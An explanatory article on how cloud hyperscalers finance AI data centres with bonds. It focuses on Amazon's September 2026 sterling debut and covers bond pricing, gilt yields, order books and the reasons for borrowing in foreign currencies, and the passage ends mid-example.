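# Amazon's first sterling bond and the hyperscalers' borrowing in foreign currencies

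## Why cash-rich cloud companies sell bonds, and how a bond sale is priced

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta (the parent of Facebook), Microsoft and Oracle. Until recently they could pay for most of their buildings and computers from their earnings. Data centres for artificial intelligence cost more than those earnings can cover, and since the start of 2025 the companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars by selling bonds. Most of the bonds are in US dollars, but in 2026 the companies also borrowed heavily in euros, pounds, Swiss francs and other currencies. Amazon sold its first bonds in pounds that September, raising £4.25 billion (Business Quarter, *Amazon raises £4.25bn in sterling bond debut*, 2026).

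### What a bond pays

A bond is a loan split into small pieces that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, or issuer, promises to pay fixed interest each year and to return the face value on a set date, called the maturity. The coupon is the yearly interest as a percentage of face value.

Take an invented company that sells a ten-year bond with a coupon of 5.75%. For every £100 of face value, the holder gets £5.75 a year for ten years and then the £100 back. An investor who pays exactly £100 earns 5.75% a year. One who pays less earns more, because the payments stay the same and there is a small gain at the end. The yield is the yearly return to a buyer who holds the bond to maturity, given the price paid. It is the rate y that makes the future payments worth today's price P:

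P = C/(1+y) + C/(1+y)² + … + (C + 100)/(1+y)ⁿ

Here C is the coupon payment and n is the number of years. At a price of £99.63, the invented bond yields 5.80%. If investors demanded a 6.30% yield just after the sale, the price would drop to about £96. The company would still pay £5.75 a year, and whoever held the bond would bear the loss.

Investors compare that yield with what a government pays to borrow in the same currency for about the same time. The usual benchmarks are British gilts, German Bunds and US Treasuries. The difference between the company's yield and the government's is the spread, which traders measure in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If ten-year gilts yield 4.80%, the invented bond has a spread of 100 basis points. The spread pays investors for the risk that the company defaults and for holding something harder to sell than a gilt. It also tends to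 widen when a company sells more bonds than investors readily want.

A company can therefore influence only one of the two parts of its interest bill. Ten-year US Treasuries yielded more than 5.3% in early October 2026, the highest since 2002, according to *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP carried in The Straits Times. At that level, even the safest company pays well over 5% to borrow dollars for ten years.

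The spread depends a good deal on the company's credit rating, a grade that agencies such as S&P and Moody's give its ability to repay. On S&P's scale, ratings from AAA down to BBB- are investment grade, and anything lower is high-yield, or "junk", which many funds have rules against buying. Some hyperscalers are closer to junk than others. In July 2026 S&P cut Oracle to one notch above it, citing the company's AI spending (Dina, 2026, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*). Oracle's debt had by then reached about 2.5 times its yearly sales.

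### How a large sale runs

The company first hires a group of banks to manage the sale and tell investors which currency it wants to borrow and for how long. A big sale usually comes in several tranches, each with its own maturity and coupon, because investors want to lend for different lengths of time. A life insurer with pensions to pay in 2045 looks for long bonds, while a fund that may need its money back soon prefers three years. Amazon split its dollar sale of July 2026, worth at least $25 billion, into eight tranches, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026).

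Next the banks announce initial guidance, the spread they first suggest for each tranche, which they deliberately make generous. Suppose the invented company wants about £500 million, and its banks start at 120 basis points over gilts, a yield of 6.00%. Fund managers send in orders, and the running total, called the order book, reaches £1.8 billion by late morning.

Because the banks have more than three times the orders they need, they cut the spread to 100 basis points. Some investors shrink their orders or drop out, and the book falls to £1.5 billion, which is still plenty. The company decides to borrow £600 million instead of £500 million. The banks then fix the yield at 5.80%, choose a round coupon just below it (5.75%), and calculate the price, £99.63. They share out the bonds, and most buyers get less than they asked for.

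Those 20 basis points save the company £1.2 million a year, or £12 million over the life of the bond. On a $25 billion sale, every 10 basis points comes to $25 million a year.

An order book is a rough guide to demand. Investors who expect the banks to cut their allocation often order more than they want, and the peak figure includes orders that investors withdraw once the spread tightens. The ratio of the final book to the final deal size is a better measure, and in the example it is 2.5 rather than 3.6.

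The process is quick. One of Amazon's banks had sent out a memo about the sterling sale by 8 September 2026 (Business Standard, *Amazon hires banks for first sterling bond sale to fund AI expansion*, 2026), and Amazon had raised £4.25 billion by the morning of 10 September.

### Amazon's cash, and where it goes

Amazon does not appear to need a loan. For the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion and a record operating margin of 13.9%. Its operating cash flow over the twelve months to 30 September was $168.3 billion, up 29% on the year before. Operating cash flow is the cash that comes in from customers minus the cash spent running the business, before subtracting the cost of new buildings and equipment.

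Free cash flow does subtract it, and Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion. A year earlier it had been plus $14.8 billion. The two measures together give the size of the building bill:

| Twelve months to 30 September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $130.7bn | $168.3bn |
| Property and equipment, net of sales and incentives | $115.9bn | $210.7bn |
| Free cash flow | $14.8bn | −$42.4bn |

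Cash from operations grew by $37.6 billion and capital spending by $94.8 billion, so the extra cash covered only about 40% of the extra spending. Amazon attributes the increase in spending mainly to AI.

Amazon can report record margins while running short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A server that costs $50,000 and lasts five years reduces profit by $10,000 a year, but Amazon spends the whole $50,000 when it pays for the server. A company that is building very fast can therefore report rising profits for years while its cash runs down. The depreciation reduces profit in later years, by which time Amazon hopes to have more customers.

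Amazon has a similar gap between its planned spending and its operating cash flow. In July, Stanciuc put the AI infrastructure push at $200 billion. By October, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion, roughly $52 billion more than its operating cash flow of $168.3 billion. The comparison is loose because the plan covers the calendar year, while the cash flow runs from October 2025 to September 2026. Amazon's cash flow is growing, so the true gap for 2026 is probably somewhat smaller.

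By 9 September, Amazon had issued bonds worth over $92 billion in 2026, more than any other hyperscaler, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *亞馬遜丨首次發行英鎊債 傳已獲逾1234億認購* (2026). That is more than twice its negative free cash flow, partly because free cash flow excludes some uses of cash, such as repaying old bonds or buying stakes in other companies. Amazon is probably also raising money before it needs it. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, projects that revenue at AWS, its cloud business, will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would require many more data centres.

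Amazon could issue new shares or build more slowly instead, but new shares would give away part of the company and slower building would leave customers to its rivals. Bonds avoid both problems, and in most countries a company can deduct the interest from its taxable profit. The interest has also been small so far. The five hyperscalers together paid $10 billion on their debt in 2025, Dina reported, more than double the 2019 figure but little compared with the roughly $64 billion of cash flow that Google brought in during a single quarter. However, bondholders expect their money whether or not the data centres fill up. AWS sales grew 39% in the third quarter, to $46.0 billion. That growth is a strong reason to borrow if demand continues, but some of Amazon's bonds run for decades.

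### How much the group has borrowed

The other hyperscalers have gone the same way. The fund manager Vanguard has added up bond sales and capital spending for all five, and the trade magazine Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers* published the results:

| Year | Bonds sold | Share of US investment-grade supply | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $50bn | 4% | $97bn |
| 2021 | $41.7bn | 4% | $131bn |
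| 2022 | $47.9bn | 6% | $159bn |
| 2023 | $17.2bn | 2% | $154bn |
| 2024 | $20.1bn | 2% | $241bn |
| 2025 | $93.3bn | 6% | $416bn |
| 2026 | $132bn (to 31 July) | 11% | $777bn (forecast, full year) |

In 2024, the hyperscalers' capital spending jumped by $87 billion but their bond sales hardly moved, because they could still pay from their own cash. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also says that strong cash flows held down their need for debt until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Analysts expect capital spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027.

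Later counts are higher but hard to compare. The Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities counted $228.8 billion issued by the five companies in 2026 up to 8 October, according to a machine-written digest, 金融界's *五大云厂商2026年至今发债2288亿美元* (2026). On 28 November, EconoTimes gave a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the same five companies without naming who made the estimates. The low end nearly matches Tianfeng's figure, so it is probably the same count, seven weeks old and missing November's sales. The total by the end of November seems more likely to have been in the upper half of the range.

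Totals above $300 billion for 2026 include borrowers other than the hyperscalers. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市* (2026). The same article ranks Amazon as the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of the year, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy and ahead of France and Britain. That ranking evidently excludes much of the government debt sold at auction, or the US Treasury would be first. AFP's figure of around $500 billion in nine months covers the technology sector more broadly.

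The Federal Reserve uses a still wider measure, which counts debt for "advanced computing", including bonds that companies sell only to large institutions. This debt had passed $680 billion by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that it made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed also found that seven companies (the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom) had more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets, mostly future leases and purchase contracts. It warns that these sums are "not directly comparable" with debt because they are not discounted for the years until payment.

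### How much of it is not in dollars

According to 东方财富网's *科技巨头忙着为AI借钱 全球债市被“喂撑* (2026), Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle issued more than $300 billion of bonds between the start of 2025 and July 2026, nearly $80 billion of it in pounds, euros, yen and other currencies. About a quarter of the total was therefore outside the dollar. Vanguard's totals are lower, probably because it counted only dollar bonds. Its figures for 2025 and the first seven months of 2026 add up to $225 billion, and adding the $80 billion brings them to just over $300 billion.

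Borrowing in Europe has grown, but sources differ on how much. *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*, from the investment firm Apollo, puts hyperscaler bonds in European currencies at $48 billion so far in 2026, more than triple the total for all of 2025. Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates*, citing Reuters in early November, reports that technology companies had raised $39.3 billion in Europe in 2026, up 5% from the year before, compared with more than $250 billion in the United States.

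These two totals are hard to reconcile, because technology companies include the hyperscalers and so should have the larger total. Perhaps the Reuters figure covers only euros and leaves out pounds and Swiss francs. The growth rates are easier to reconcile. If other technology companies borrowed less in Europe than in 2025, the sector's total could barely rise while the hyperscalers' share of it rose sharply. Apollo's figure more closely matches the companies discussed here, and it implies that most of their borrowing in European currencies has happened since January 2026.

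## Amazon's sterling bond of September 2026

Amazon was the second hyperscaler to borrow in pounds, after Alphabet, which sold £5.5 billion of bonds in February 2026, including a rare 100-year bond. Amazon's sale was smaller and more conventional. It went smoothly, but investors placed far fewer orders than for Alphabet's.

### From memo to settlement

On Tuesday 8 September, one of Amazon's banks sent investors a memo telling them to expect bonds of 3, 6, 12 and 19 years, possibly as early as the next day. Murdoch and Bahceli (2026) reported the memo for the news agency Reuters in *Amazon hires banks for first ever sterling bond sale*. The memo gave no amount, so Amazon could see how many orders arrived before deciding how much to borrow.

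That Tuesday, the British government sold 30-year gilts with a face value of £4.25 billion, by chance the same sum Amazon would raise a day later. *Syndicated re-opening of £4.25 billion of 5⅜% Treasury Gilt 2056* (2026), a notice from the UK Debt Management Office, the agency that sells gilts, gives the yield as 5.8168%. That was the highest yield at any gilt sale since comparable records began in 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK gilt sale locks in record yield* (2026).

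Barclays, HSBC, J.P. Morgan and NatWest took orders for Amazon's bonds until 1pm on Wednesday. They began with spreads of 70 to 110 basis points over gilts. Orders passed £12 billion, and the banks cut the spreads by 15 to 17 basis points. At that stage Amazon expected to borrow £4 billion in four equal tranches, Bahceli reported in *Amazon set to raise over $5 billion in first sterling bond sale*. Amazon then added £250 million to the three-year tranche, which brought the total to £4.25 billion ($5.76 billion), Bahceli reported the same day in *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*.

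Investors were due to pay for the bonds on Monday 14 September, three working days later. The sizes and spreads below come from the launch notice, Credit Flow Research's *LAUNCHED* (2026).

| Tranche | Repayment date | Size | Initial guidance | Final spread | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-year | 14 September 2029 | £1.25bn | 70 bp | 53 bp | about 5.2% |
| 6-year | 14 September 2032 | £1bn | 90 bp | 75 bp | about 5.6% (estimate) |
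| 12-year | 14 September 2038 | £1bn | 105 bp | 90 bp | about 6.2% (estimate) |
| 19-year | 14 September 2045 | £1bn | 110 bp | 93 bp | about 6.7% |

Bahceli gave yields only for the shortest and longest tranches. The two estimates assume that gilt yields rose in a straight line between the maturities with known yields, and add Amazon's spread. They could be wrong by about a tenth of a percentage point. Each tranche pays a fixed coupon in two instalments a year. The launch notice came out before the banks had set the coupons, which are probably just below the yields.

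The cuts in the spreads save Amazon about £6.8 million a year at first and a total of about £66 million by 2045. Nearly half of the total comes from the 19-year tranche because it lasts so long.

The bonds carry Amazon's own credit ratings of AA from S&P, AA- from Fitch and A1 from Moody's, which are the third, fourth and fifth highest grades on the respective scales. Amazon can repay any tranche early, but for most of the tranche's life it must pay a "make-whole" price, which compensates holders for the interest they would lose. It can repay at face value only in the last month of the three-year bond or the last six months of the 19-year one. If interest rates fall in 2030, Amazon therefore cannot cheaply replace its 6.7% debt, which matters a good deal to investors who buy a 19-year bond for the income.

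### Most of the interest follows the government's rate

Most of the 6.7% yield on Amazon's 19-year bond, the longest tranche, reflects the UK government's borrowing costs rather than doubts about the company. About 5.77 percentage points are the yield on a gilt that matures in January 2045, and 0.93 points are Amazon's spread. On the three-year bond, the shortest tranche, the gilt yield is about 4.67 points and the spread 0.53. The gilt yield therefore makes up 86% of the borrowing cost on the 19-year bond and 90% on the three-year bond. This split is approximate because the yields Bahceli reported are round figures, but 5.77% is close to what the government had paid to borrow for 30 years the day before.

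The yearly interest works out as follows:

| Tranche | Yearly interest | Of which Amazon's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year | £65m | £6.6m |
| 6-year | £56m | £7.5m |
| 12-year | £62m | £9.0m |
| 19-year | £67m | £9.3m |
| Total | about £250m | about £32m |

The British government would have paid the other £218 million or so to borrow the same sums for the same periods. Amazon's total interest is about $340 million a year, which its operations bring in about every 18 hours. The annual interest will fall to about £185 million once the three-year bonds mature, and to £67 million after 2038. By 2045 Amazon will have paid roughly £2.5 billion in interest on the £4.25 billion it borrowed, with half of that interest on the 19-year tranche.

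Gilt yields were high mainly because investors feared inflation and heavy government borrowing. On 1 September the ten-year yield touched 5.25%, its highest since the 2008 financial crisis, before closing at 5.21%. *UK 30-year government bond yield hits highest level since 1998* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites analysts who traced the rise partly to tension in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices. When investors expect higher inflation, they demand a higher yield because a gilt pays a fixed number of pounds, and they also expect the Bank of England to keep its interest rate higher for longer.

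British figures that day did not help. Shop prices were 1.5% higher in August than a year earlier, compared with 0.9% in July, and food prices were up 2.8%. The government had borrowed £56.7 billion between April and July, £6 billion less than in the same months of 2025 but £2.3 billion more than the official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, had expected. The budget was not due until 28 October, so investors did not yet know how much more the government would want to borrow.

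Yields were also rising in the United States, Germany and Japan, so Amazon could not have avoided rising yields by borrowing in dollars or euros. Amazon may have contributed slightly to the rise, since Bahceli reports that the hyperscalers' heavy borrowing over the summer added to the pressure on bond markets.

The 30-year gilt gives an idea of how much the timing cost. The government first sold this gilt in May 2025 at a yield of 5.4047%, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Syndicated launch of £4.0 billion of 5⅜% Treasury Gilt 2056* (2025). By September 2026 the yield was 41 basis points higher. Amazon's banks reduced the spread on its 19-year bond by 17 basis points, less than half of that increase.

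### Fewer orders than Alphabet

When the banks cut the spreads, the order book shrank from about £12 billion to about £10.65 billion. Orders fell from three times the £4 billion that Amazon then expected to borrow to 2.5 times the £4.25 billion it did borrow. About two-thirds of the fall in that ratio came from investors dropping out or asking for less, and the rest came from Amazon borrowing more.

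Investors ordered about five times as much debt as Alphabet sold in February, according to IFR, a news service that covers new bonds. That implies orders of around £27 billion. Amazon sold about three-quarters as much debt as Alphabet but attracted well under half the orders.

Gordon Shannon, a partner at the fund manager TwentyFour Asset Management, attributed the difference to investors' concern about sustained borrowing by the hyperscalers. "It does show that demand is not unlimited," Shannon told Reuters. The two sales also differed in other ways, so it is hard to establish whether this concern caused the drop.

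Price is one reason, since Amazon lost about £1.35 billion of orders when the banks cut the spreads. But even before the cut, the order book was only three times the expected sale. If IFR's figure for Alphabet is also a peak, the fair comparison is three times against five, still a wide gap. A more generous opening offer from Alphabet's banks could explain some of it.

Higher gilt yields could have either attracted or deterred buyers. An insurer looking for income would like a 6.7% yield, while a fund manager who had just watched gilt prices fall might prefer to wait. The government's own sale drew £87.2 billion of orders, more than 20 times the amount on offer, for a bond that runs eleven years longer than Amazon's longest. Some of those orders were surely inflated, and gilts carry almost no risk of default and attract buyers who would never consider a corporate bond. Still, demand on that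 scale suggests that investors were not avoiding long-term debt in pounds.

The mix of maturities probably explains part of the difference. A 100-year bond from a technology company is unusual, and it may have drawn orders from investors who would not have bid for shorter bonds. Amazon offered no bond with a comparable maturity.

There is little sign, though, that investors disliked Amazon's 19-year tranche. Robert Schiffman and Suchi Trivedi of the research service Bloomberg Intelligence had called it a test of investors' willingness to lend for longer to meet AI-linked needs. The tranche's spread fell by 17 basis points, as much as the three-year spread. At the final prices, investors accepted a spread over gilts only three basis points wider for 19 years than for 12, compared with five in the initial guidance. The one hint of weaker demand for the 19-year tranche is that Amazon put the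 extra £250 million into the three-year tranche. Orders may have been strongest there, or Amazon may have preferred the lower rate. Bahceli reports only the total orders across all tranches, so the report doesn't show which explanation is right.

The best evidence for Shannon's explanation comes from the dollar market, where Amazon's previous bond sale, in July, had also met weaker demand than its earlier ones. Large bond buyers were warning over the summer that the dollar market showed signs of "indigestion". Gilt yields and the appeal of a 100-year sterling bond cannot explain the weaker demand for dollar bonds. Amazon had already borrowed heavily in 2026, and many funds limit how much they lend to any one company or industry. Under such limits, a British fund that bought Alphabet's bonds in February had less room for Amazon's in September.

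Shannon is probably right about the main cause, though the 100-year bond makes the comparison look worse than it should. The effect on Amazon was small, since its banks still cut the spreads on every tranche and it borrowed more than it had expected to. The Next Web's *Amazon sells its first sterling bonds, taking 2026 borrowing past $92bn* (2026) described even the initial spreads as a normal premium for a company of Amazon's standing. Drawing on the Bloomberg Intelligence note, it warned instead about some later sale, when the same few companies come back to the same buyers for the fifteenth time.

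### Who wants a 19-year bond in pounds

British pension schemes and insurers are the natural buyers of long sterling bonds, because they have promised to pay pensions in pounds for decades to come. They want assets whose value moves in line with the value of those promises.

If an insurer owes £100 million of pensions in 2045, 19 years away, it needs to set aside about £29.2 million today at an interest rate of 6.7%. If the rate then drops to 5.7%, the money grows more slowly, so the insurer needs £34.9 million. It is now £5.7 million short, even though it owes the pensioners the same amount as before.

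Bonds can fill much of that gap, because their prices rise when interest rates fall. If the insurer had put its £29.2 million into 19-year bonds with a 6.7% coupon, they would gain about 11%, or £3.3 million. Three-year bonds with the same coupon would gain less than 3%, or about £0.8 million. Even the 19-year bonds would not close the gap completely, because they pay out much of their money as interest well before 2045. The insurer would also need some longer bonds, or derivatives with the same effect.

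If rates rise instead, the bonds lose value, but the insurer also needs less money to cover the payments it has promised. An insurer can therefore be fairly comfortable owning a long bond that would worry another investor.

Gilts do this at least as well as Amazon's bonds, and with less risk. But Amazon pays 0.93 percentage points more, which on £29.2 million is about £270,000 a year. An insurer that plans to hold the bond to maturity, and is confident that Amazon will keep paying, can keep the difference. A dollar bond from Amazon would be less suitable, because the pensions are in pounds and the insurer would have to hedge against exchange-rate changes.

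This source of demand has shrunk. Many company pension schemes that promise a set income closed to new members years ago. As the remaining members age, their pensions fall due sooner, and the schemes have less use for very long bonds. The Debt Management Office has adjusted to this change and expects ordinary long-dated gilts to make up less than 10% of the £246 billion it plans to sell in the current financial year, according to Business Quarter. The change may also be why Amazon stopped at 19 years, though Alphabet had found buyers for a much longer bond.

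Plenty of demand remains for long-dated sterling debt at yields near 6%. Domestic investors bought about 71% of the 30-year gilt sold the day before Amazon's bond, compared with 77% when the government first sold that gilt in 2025. Jessica Pulay, chief executive of the Debt Management Office, said the gilt sale reflected the continued importance of 30-year gilts to "investors seeking long-dated sterling assets", according to AJ Bell's *UK pays record yield on 30-year gilt despite bumper demand*.

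The Next Web noted that nobody had said who bought Amazon's bonds, but still concluded that British retirement savings were helping to pay for the American AI build-out. That is quite likely for the 19-year tranche, but unproven. Foreign funds can also buy sterling bonds, and the three-year tranche, the largest of the four, would suit a bank or a short-term bond fund better than a pension scheme.

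Members of the public almost certainly did not buy the bonds directly, because the banks marketed them only to professional investors and the smallest holding is £100,000. A British household that has lent money to Amazon has probably done so through a pension, an insurance policy or an investment fund, and may well not know it.

### Chips that wear out long before 2045

Amazon said it would use the money for "general corporate purposes", which Credit Flow Research says may include repaying debt, buying other companies, day-to-day funding, capital spending and buying back Amazon's own shares. News reports described the sale as a way to pay for AI, but Amazon did not commit the money to that. The label makes little practical difference, because the £4.25 billion helped to cover Amazon's negative free cash flow either way.

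The Next Web points out that AI chips have a useful life of "a handful of years" before better ones replace them, while Amazon has until 2045 to repay the 19-year bond. If chips last about five years, a set that Amazon bought in 2026 would need replacing in 2031, 2036 and 2041. The buildings should last longer, but Amazon is designing them for hardware that does not exist yet, so nobody can be sure how well they will suit it.

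Bankers usually worry about the opposite mismatch, in which a borrower pays for a long-lived asset with short-term loans and has to keep finding new lenders. Amazon avoids that problem because nobody can demand the £1 billion back before 2045, as long as the company keeps to the terms. In exchange, it will still be paying about £67 million a year long after the first chips have been scrapped. Those payments will be manageable if the chips earn back their cost in four or five years, but otherwise another part of the business will have to cover them.

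That other part of the business is the main answer to the concern. The bonds are "senior unsecured" notes, so holders have a claim on Amazon as a whole, not on any particular data centre. The company repays them from everything it earns, including online shopping, advertising and cloud services that have nothing to do with AI. At the current rate, its operations bring in enough cash to repay the 19-year tranche in about three days. A lender whose only security was the chips in a data centre would ask for a much higher spread or a much shorter loan.

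The mismatch is also smaller for the whole sale than for the 19-year tranche alone. Amazon has to repay £2.25 billion, more than half the total, within six years, and the average maturity is a little under ten years.

The answer is weaker for Amazon's debt as a whole. The Next Web puts its total borrowing at more than $225 billion, which is well over a year of operating cash flow, and Amazon is currently spending more than its operations bring in. Nineteen years is also a long time in this industry. In 2007, AWS was about a year old, and few people buying an Amazon bond then would have guessed that it would become one of the company's most important businesses. The buyer of a 2045 bond has to hope that the next 19 years go as well for Amazon, but will earn only 6.7% even if they go better, because any further gains go to shareholders.

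If holders recovered 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption for this kind of debt, they would lose 60%. A spread of 0.93% a year would then cover a yearly chance of default of about 1.55% (0.93 divided by 0.6), or roughly one chance in four over 19 years. Companies with ratings like Amazon's have defaulted far less often than that. Part of the spread compensates lenders for the difficulty of selling the bond, so the true break-even chance is lower, but lenders still seem to have a reasonable margin for error.

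Bondholders could lose money even without a default. If the AI spending went badly and investors demanded an extra percentage point of yield to hold Amazon's debt, the price of the 19-year bond would fall by about a tenth. An insurer could keep the bond until it matures in 2045, although it might have to hold more capital against it in the meantime. A fund whose clients wanted their money back would have to sell at the lower price.

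### The bonds since the sale

Corporate bonds mostly trade privately between banks and fund managers, so their prices are harder to follow than share prices, but gilts give a fair idea of the direction. On 1 October the 30-year gilt yield reached 6.029%, its highest since January 1998, according to Business Quarter's *UK borrowing costs hit three-decade high* (2026). That was 21 basis points more than the government had paid on the day before Amazon's sale. The ten-year yield was about 5.51%, up 30 basis points since the start of September.

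If the yield on 19-year gilts rose by a similar amount and Amazon's spread stayed the same, the 19-year bond lost between £2 and £3 for every £100 in its first three weeks. The three-year bond probably lost less than £1. Each ten-basis-point change in the spread would also move the price of the 19-year bond by about £1.

These are paper losses for anyone who holds the bonds to maturity, but they can build up. Investors who bought the 30-year gilt at its first sale in May 2025 paid £99.57 for each £100 of face value. Sixteen months later the government was selling the same bond for £93.81.

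Amazon was lucky with the date. If it had waited until 1 October and paid the same spread, the 19-year tranche would have cost £2 million to £3 million more a year until 2045.

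## Why borrow in another currency, and what it costs in dollars

In September Amazon agreed to pay about 6.7% a year to borrow pounds for 19 years. Two months earlier it had borrowed dollars for 20 years at a coupon of 6.0%. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the sterling bond costs more, because interest rates in different currencies aren't directly comparable. A company may also want foreign debt even when it saves no money.

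Bankers and analysts usually give four reasons for borrowing in another currency. No single market can absorb so much debt at a steady price. Borrowing abroad may be cheaper even after hedging, which means fixing the exchange rate in advance. A company can pay foreign debt out of foreign earnings. Lenders in some countries are also especially keen on certain maturities. For Amazon, the evidence is strongest for the first reason, the limits of the dollar market, and weakest for a saving after hedging.

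### Two dollar sales, four months apart

Amazon sold $37 billion of dollar bonds in March 2026 and another $25 billion on 7 July. Both sales included bonds due in 2036 and 2046, so the coupons give a good idea of how much dearer the money had become:

| Repayment year | Coupon in March | Coupon in July | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 4.875% | 5.3% | 42.5 bp |
| 2046 | 5.65% | 6.0% | 35 bp |

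Some of the increase came from higher US Treasury yields and some from a wider spread. Trading on the day of the July sale gives a rough split for the 2046 bonds. The March bond's spread over Treasuries widened by about 21 basis points, to 97, as investors sold it to make room for the new one, according to 金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026). The new bond must have offered a similar spread, or buyers would have preferred the old one. The remaining 14 or so of the 35 basis points reflect Treasury yields and any change in Amazon's spread between March and early July.

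Bank of America estimated that Amazon paid 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds to complete the deal, Fortune (2026) reported.

Treasury yields probably mattered more for the 2036 bonds. Andrzej Skiba of the fund manager RBC BlueBay put the premium over Amazon's existing bonds at 10 to 15 basis points for the sale as a whole. If the premium was the same on the ten-year bonds, around 30 of the 42.5 basis points came from elsewhere, mostly from Treasuries. These splits could easily be off by five basis points because companies round their coupons, but they still suggest that investors' reluctance cost Amazon more on the longer bonds.

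Demand for Amazon's July bond sale was clearly weaker than in March. Orders peaked at $62 billion, about half the March figure, according to Transport Topics' *Latest Amazon bond demand cools after March debt sale*. Bank of America said orders were 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times in March, and called the July sale the weakest new issue by a hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale of October 2025.

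Those ratios use peak orders. After the banks cut the spreads, the July order book shrank to almost $41 billion, or 1.6 times the deal, according to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*. That was a third below the peak. In the sterling sale two months later, Amazon lost only about a ninth of its orders at the same stage and ended with 2.5 times the deal, so sterling investors were keener than the dollar investors had been.

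The size of the dollar sales accounts for some of the weakness, because investors' cash does not grow in proportion to a company's borrowing. Orders for US investment-grade bonds averaged about 4.1 times the deal size in early 2026, according to Bloomberg data in Treasury & Risk (2026), so even Amazon's March sale was below average.

### Why investors held back

By early July, six technology companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) had sold about $182 billion of investment-grade dollar bonds in 2026, up from less than $13 billion in the same period of 2025. They accounted for nearly 15% of the year's US investment-grade sales, 金融界 reported, and Amazon's bond sale was the seventh of at least $25 billion by a technology company that year, more such sales than in the previous six years combined.

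Funds' limits on lending to one company were not the only reason investors held back. John Lloyd, a fund manager at Janus Henderson, compared selling old hyperscaler bonds to buy new ones with selling one house to buy another, except that most investors already own plenty of these bonds. Brij Khurana of Wellington Management said the same companies will probably sell more bonds within months, so investors do not want to buy too much of any one company's debt now.

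An investor who bought the 2046 bond in March 2026 at close to face value would have done better to wait. By the time Amazon offered a 6.0% coupon, the bond was worth about $96 per $100 of face value. Buyers who expect that to happen again will demand a higher yield now or buy less.

The direct cost to Amazon was modest, since the July premium of 10 to 15 basis points on $25 billion is $25 million to $37.5 million a year. But the sale pushed down the prices of Amazon's older bonds, which banks use as the starting point for pricing the next sale. S&P warned at the end of July that hyperscalers were paying more above risk-free rates than before, according to Fortune (2026), and expected them and related companies such as Nvidia to sell $400 billion of bonds over the year. A company that plans to keep borrowing on this scale has good reason to look for lenders who do not already own its debt.

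Amazon had been borrowing in foreign currencies since March. By the end of the July sale, it had borrowed $92 billion in 2026. Two sales in US dollars raised $62 billion of that, and the other $30 billion or so, about a third, was in euros, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars.

Randy Vogel, head of fixed income at the asset manager Wilmington Trust, gives the same explanation for the euro sales in Marketplace's *Why big tech is raising money in euros* (2026). He says some investors are worried about the amount of debt and others have reached their limits, so the companies "have had to tap other sources of funding".

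Foreign markets provide less new money than this suggests, because many large fund managers buy bonds in several currencies. A global fund with a limit on Amazon will probably count its dollar, euro and sterling bonds together. Bond prices are also linked across currencies. On the day of the July sale, Amazon's and Alphabet's Canadian-dollar bonds weakened along with their US-dollar bonds. Amazon gains most from lenders who need assets in their own currency, such as British insurers.

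Dan Mead, who runs investment-grade bond underwriting at Bank of America, argues that a company with very large borrowing needs does better to sell bonds only once or twice a year, because it pays less and has fewer chances of selling on a bad day. The sterling sale was at least Amazon's sixth of 2026, but only two of those were in dollars. With several currencies to choose from, Amazon could raise money every couple of months without asking the same investors each time.

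### Why a lower rate is not always cheaper

Amazon's three long bonds of 2026 carry very different rates:

| Bond | Sold | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Euro, due 2045 | March | 4.45% coupon |
| Dollar, due 2046 | July | 6.0% coupon |
| Sterling, due 2045 | September | about 6.7% yield |

The different dates explain part of the gap. By early October the US government was paying as much to borrow for ten years as Amazon had in July, so a new 20-year dollar bond in September would very likely have cost Amazon more than 6.0%.

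Rates would have differed even on the same day, because each currency has its own inflation outlook and central bank. The widest gap is between francs and pounds. Amazon pays 1.675% on a 12-year franc bond due in May 2038, according to cash.ch, and about 6.2% on the sterling bond due that September. The sterling rate is almost four times the franc rate, even though the risk of default is the same.

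Winnie Cisar of the research firm CreditSights told Marketplace that companies can sometimes borrow in Europe at rates more than 1.5 percentage points lower than in the United States. The rate on Amazon's euro bonds is 1.55 points lower than on its dollar bonds. On €1 billion, that would save €15.5 million a year if exchange rates never moved.

But an unhedged euro bond is partly a bet on the exchange rate if Amazon changes the euros into dollars, spends them in the United States, and has to buy euros back to pay its lenders. The saving disappears if the euro rises by about 1.5% a year, or about 32% by 2045, which is a large rise but a possible one over 19 years. A faster rise would make the euro bond more expensive than the dollar bond, while a fall in the euro would save Amazon more than the headline gap.

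Amazon could avoid the bet by agreeing today on a price for the euros it will buy later, but that price normally cancels the saving. In an example with invented rates, a company needs $110 for a year, one euro costs $1.10, and the company can borrow dollars at 5% or euros at 3%.

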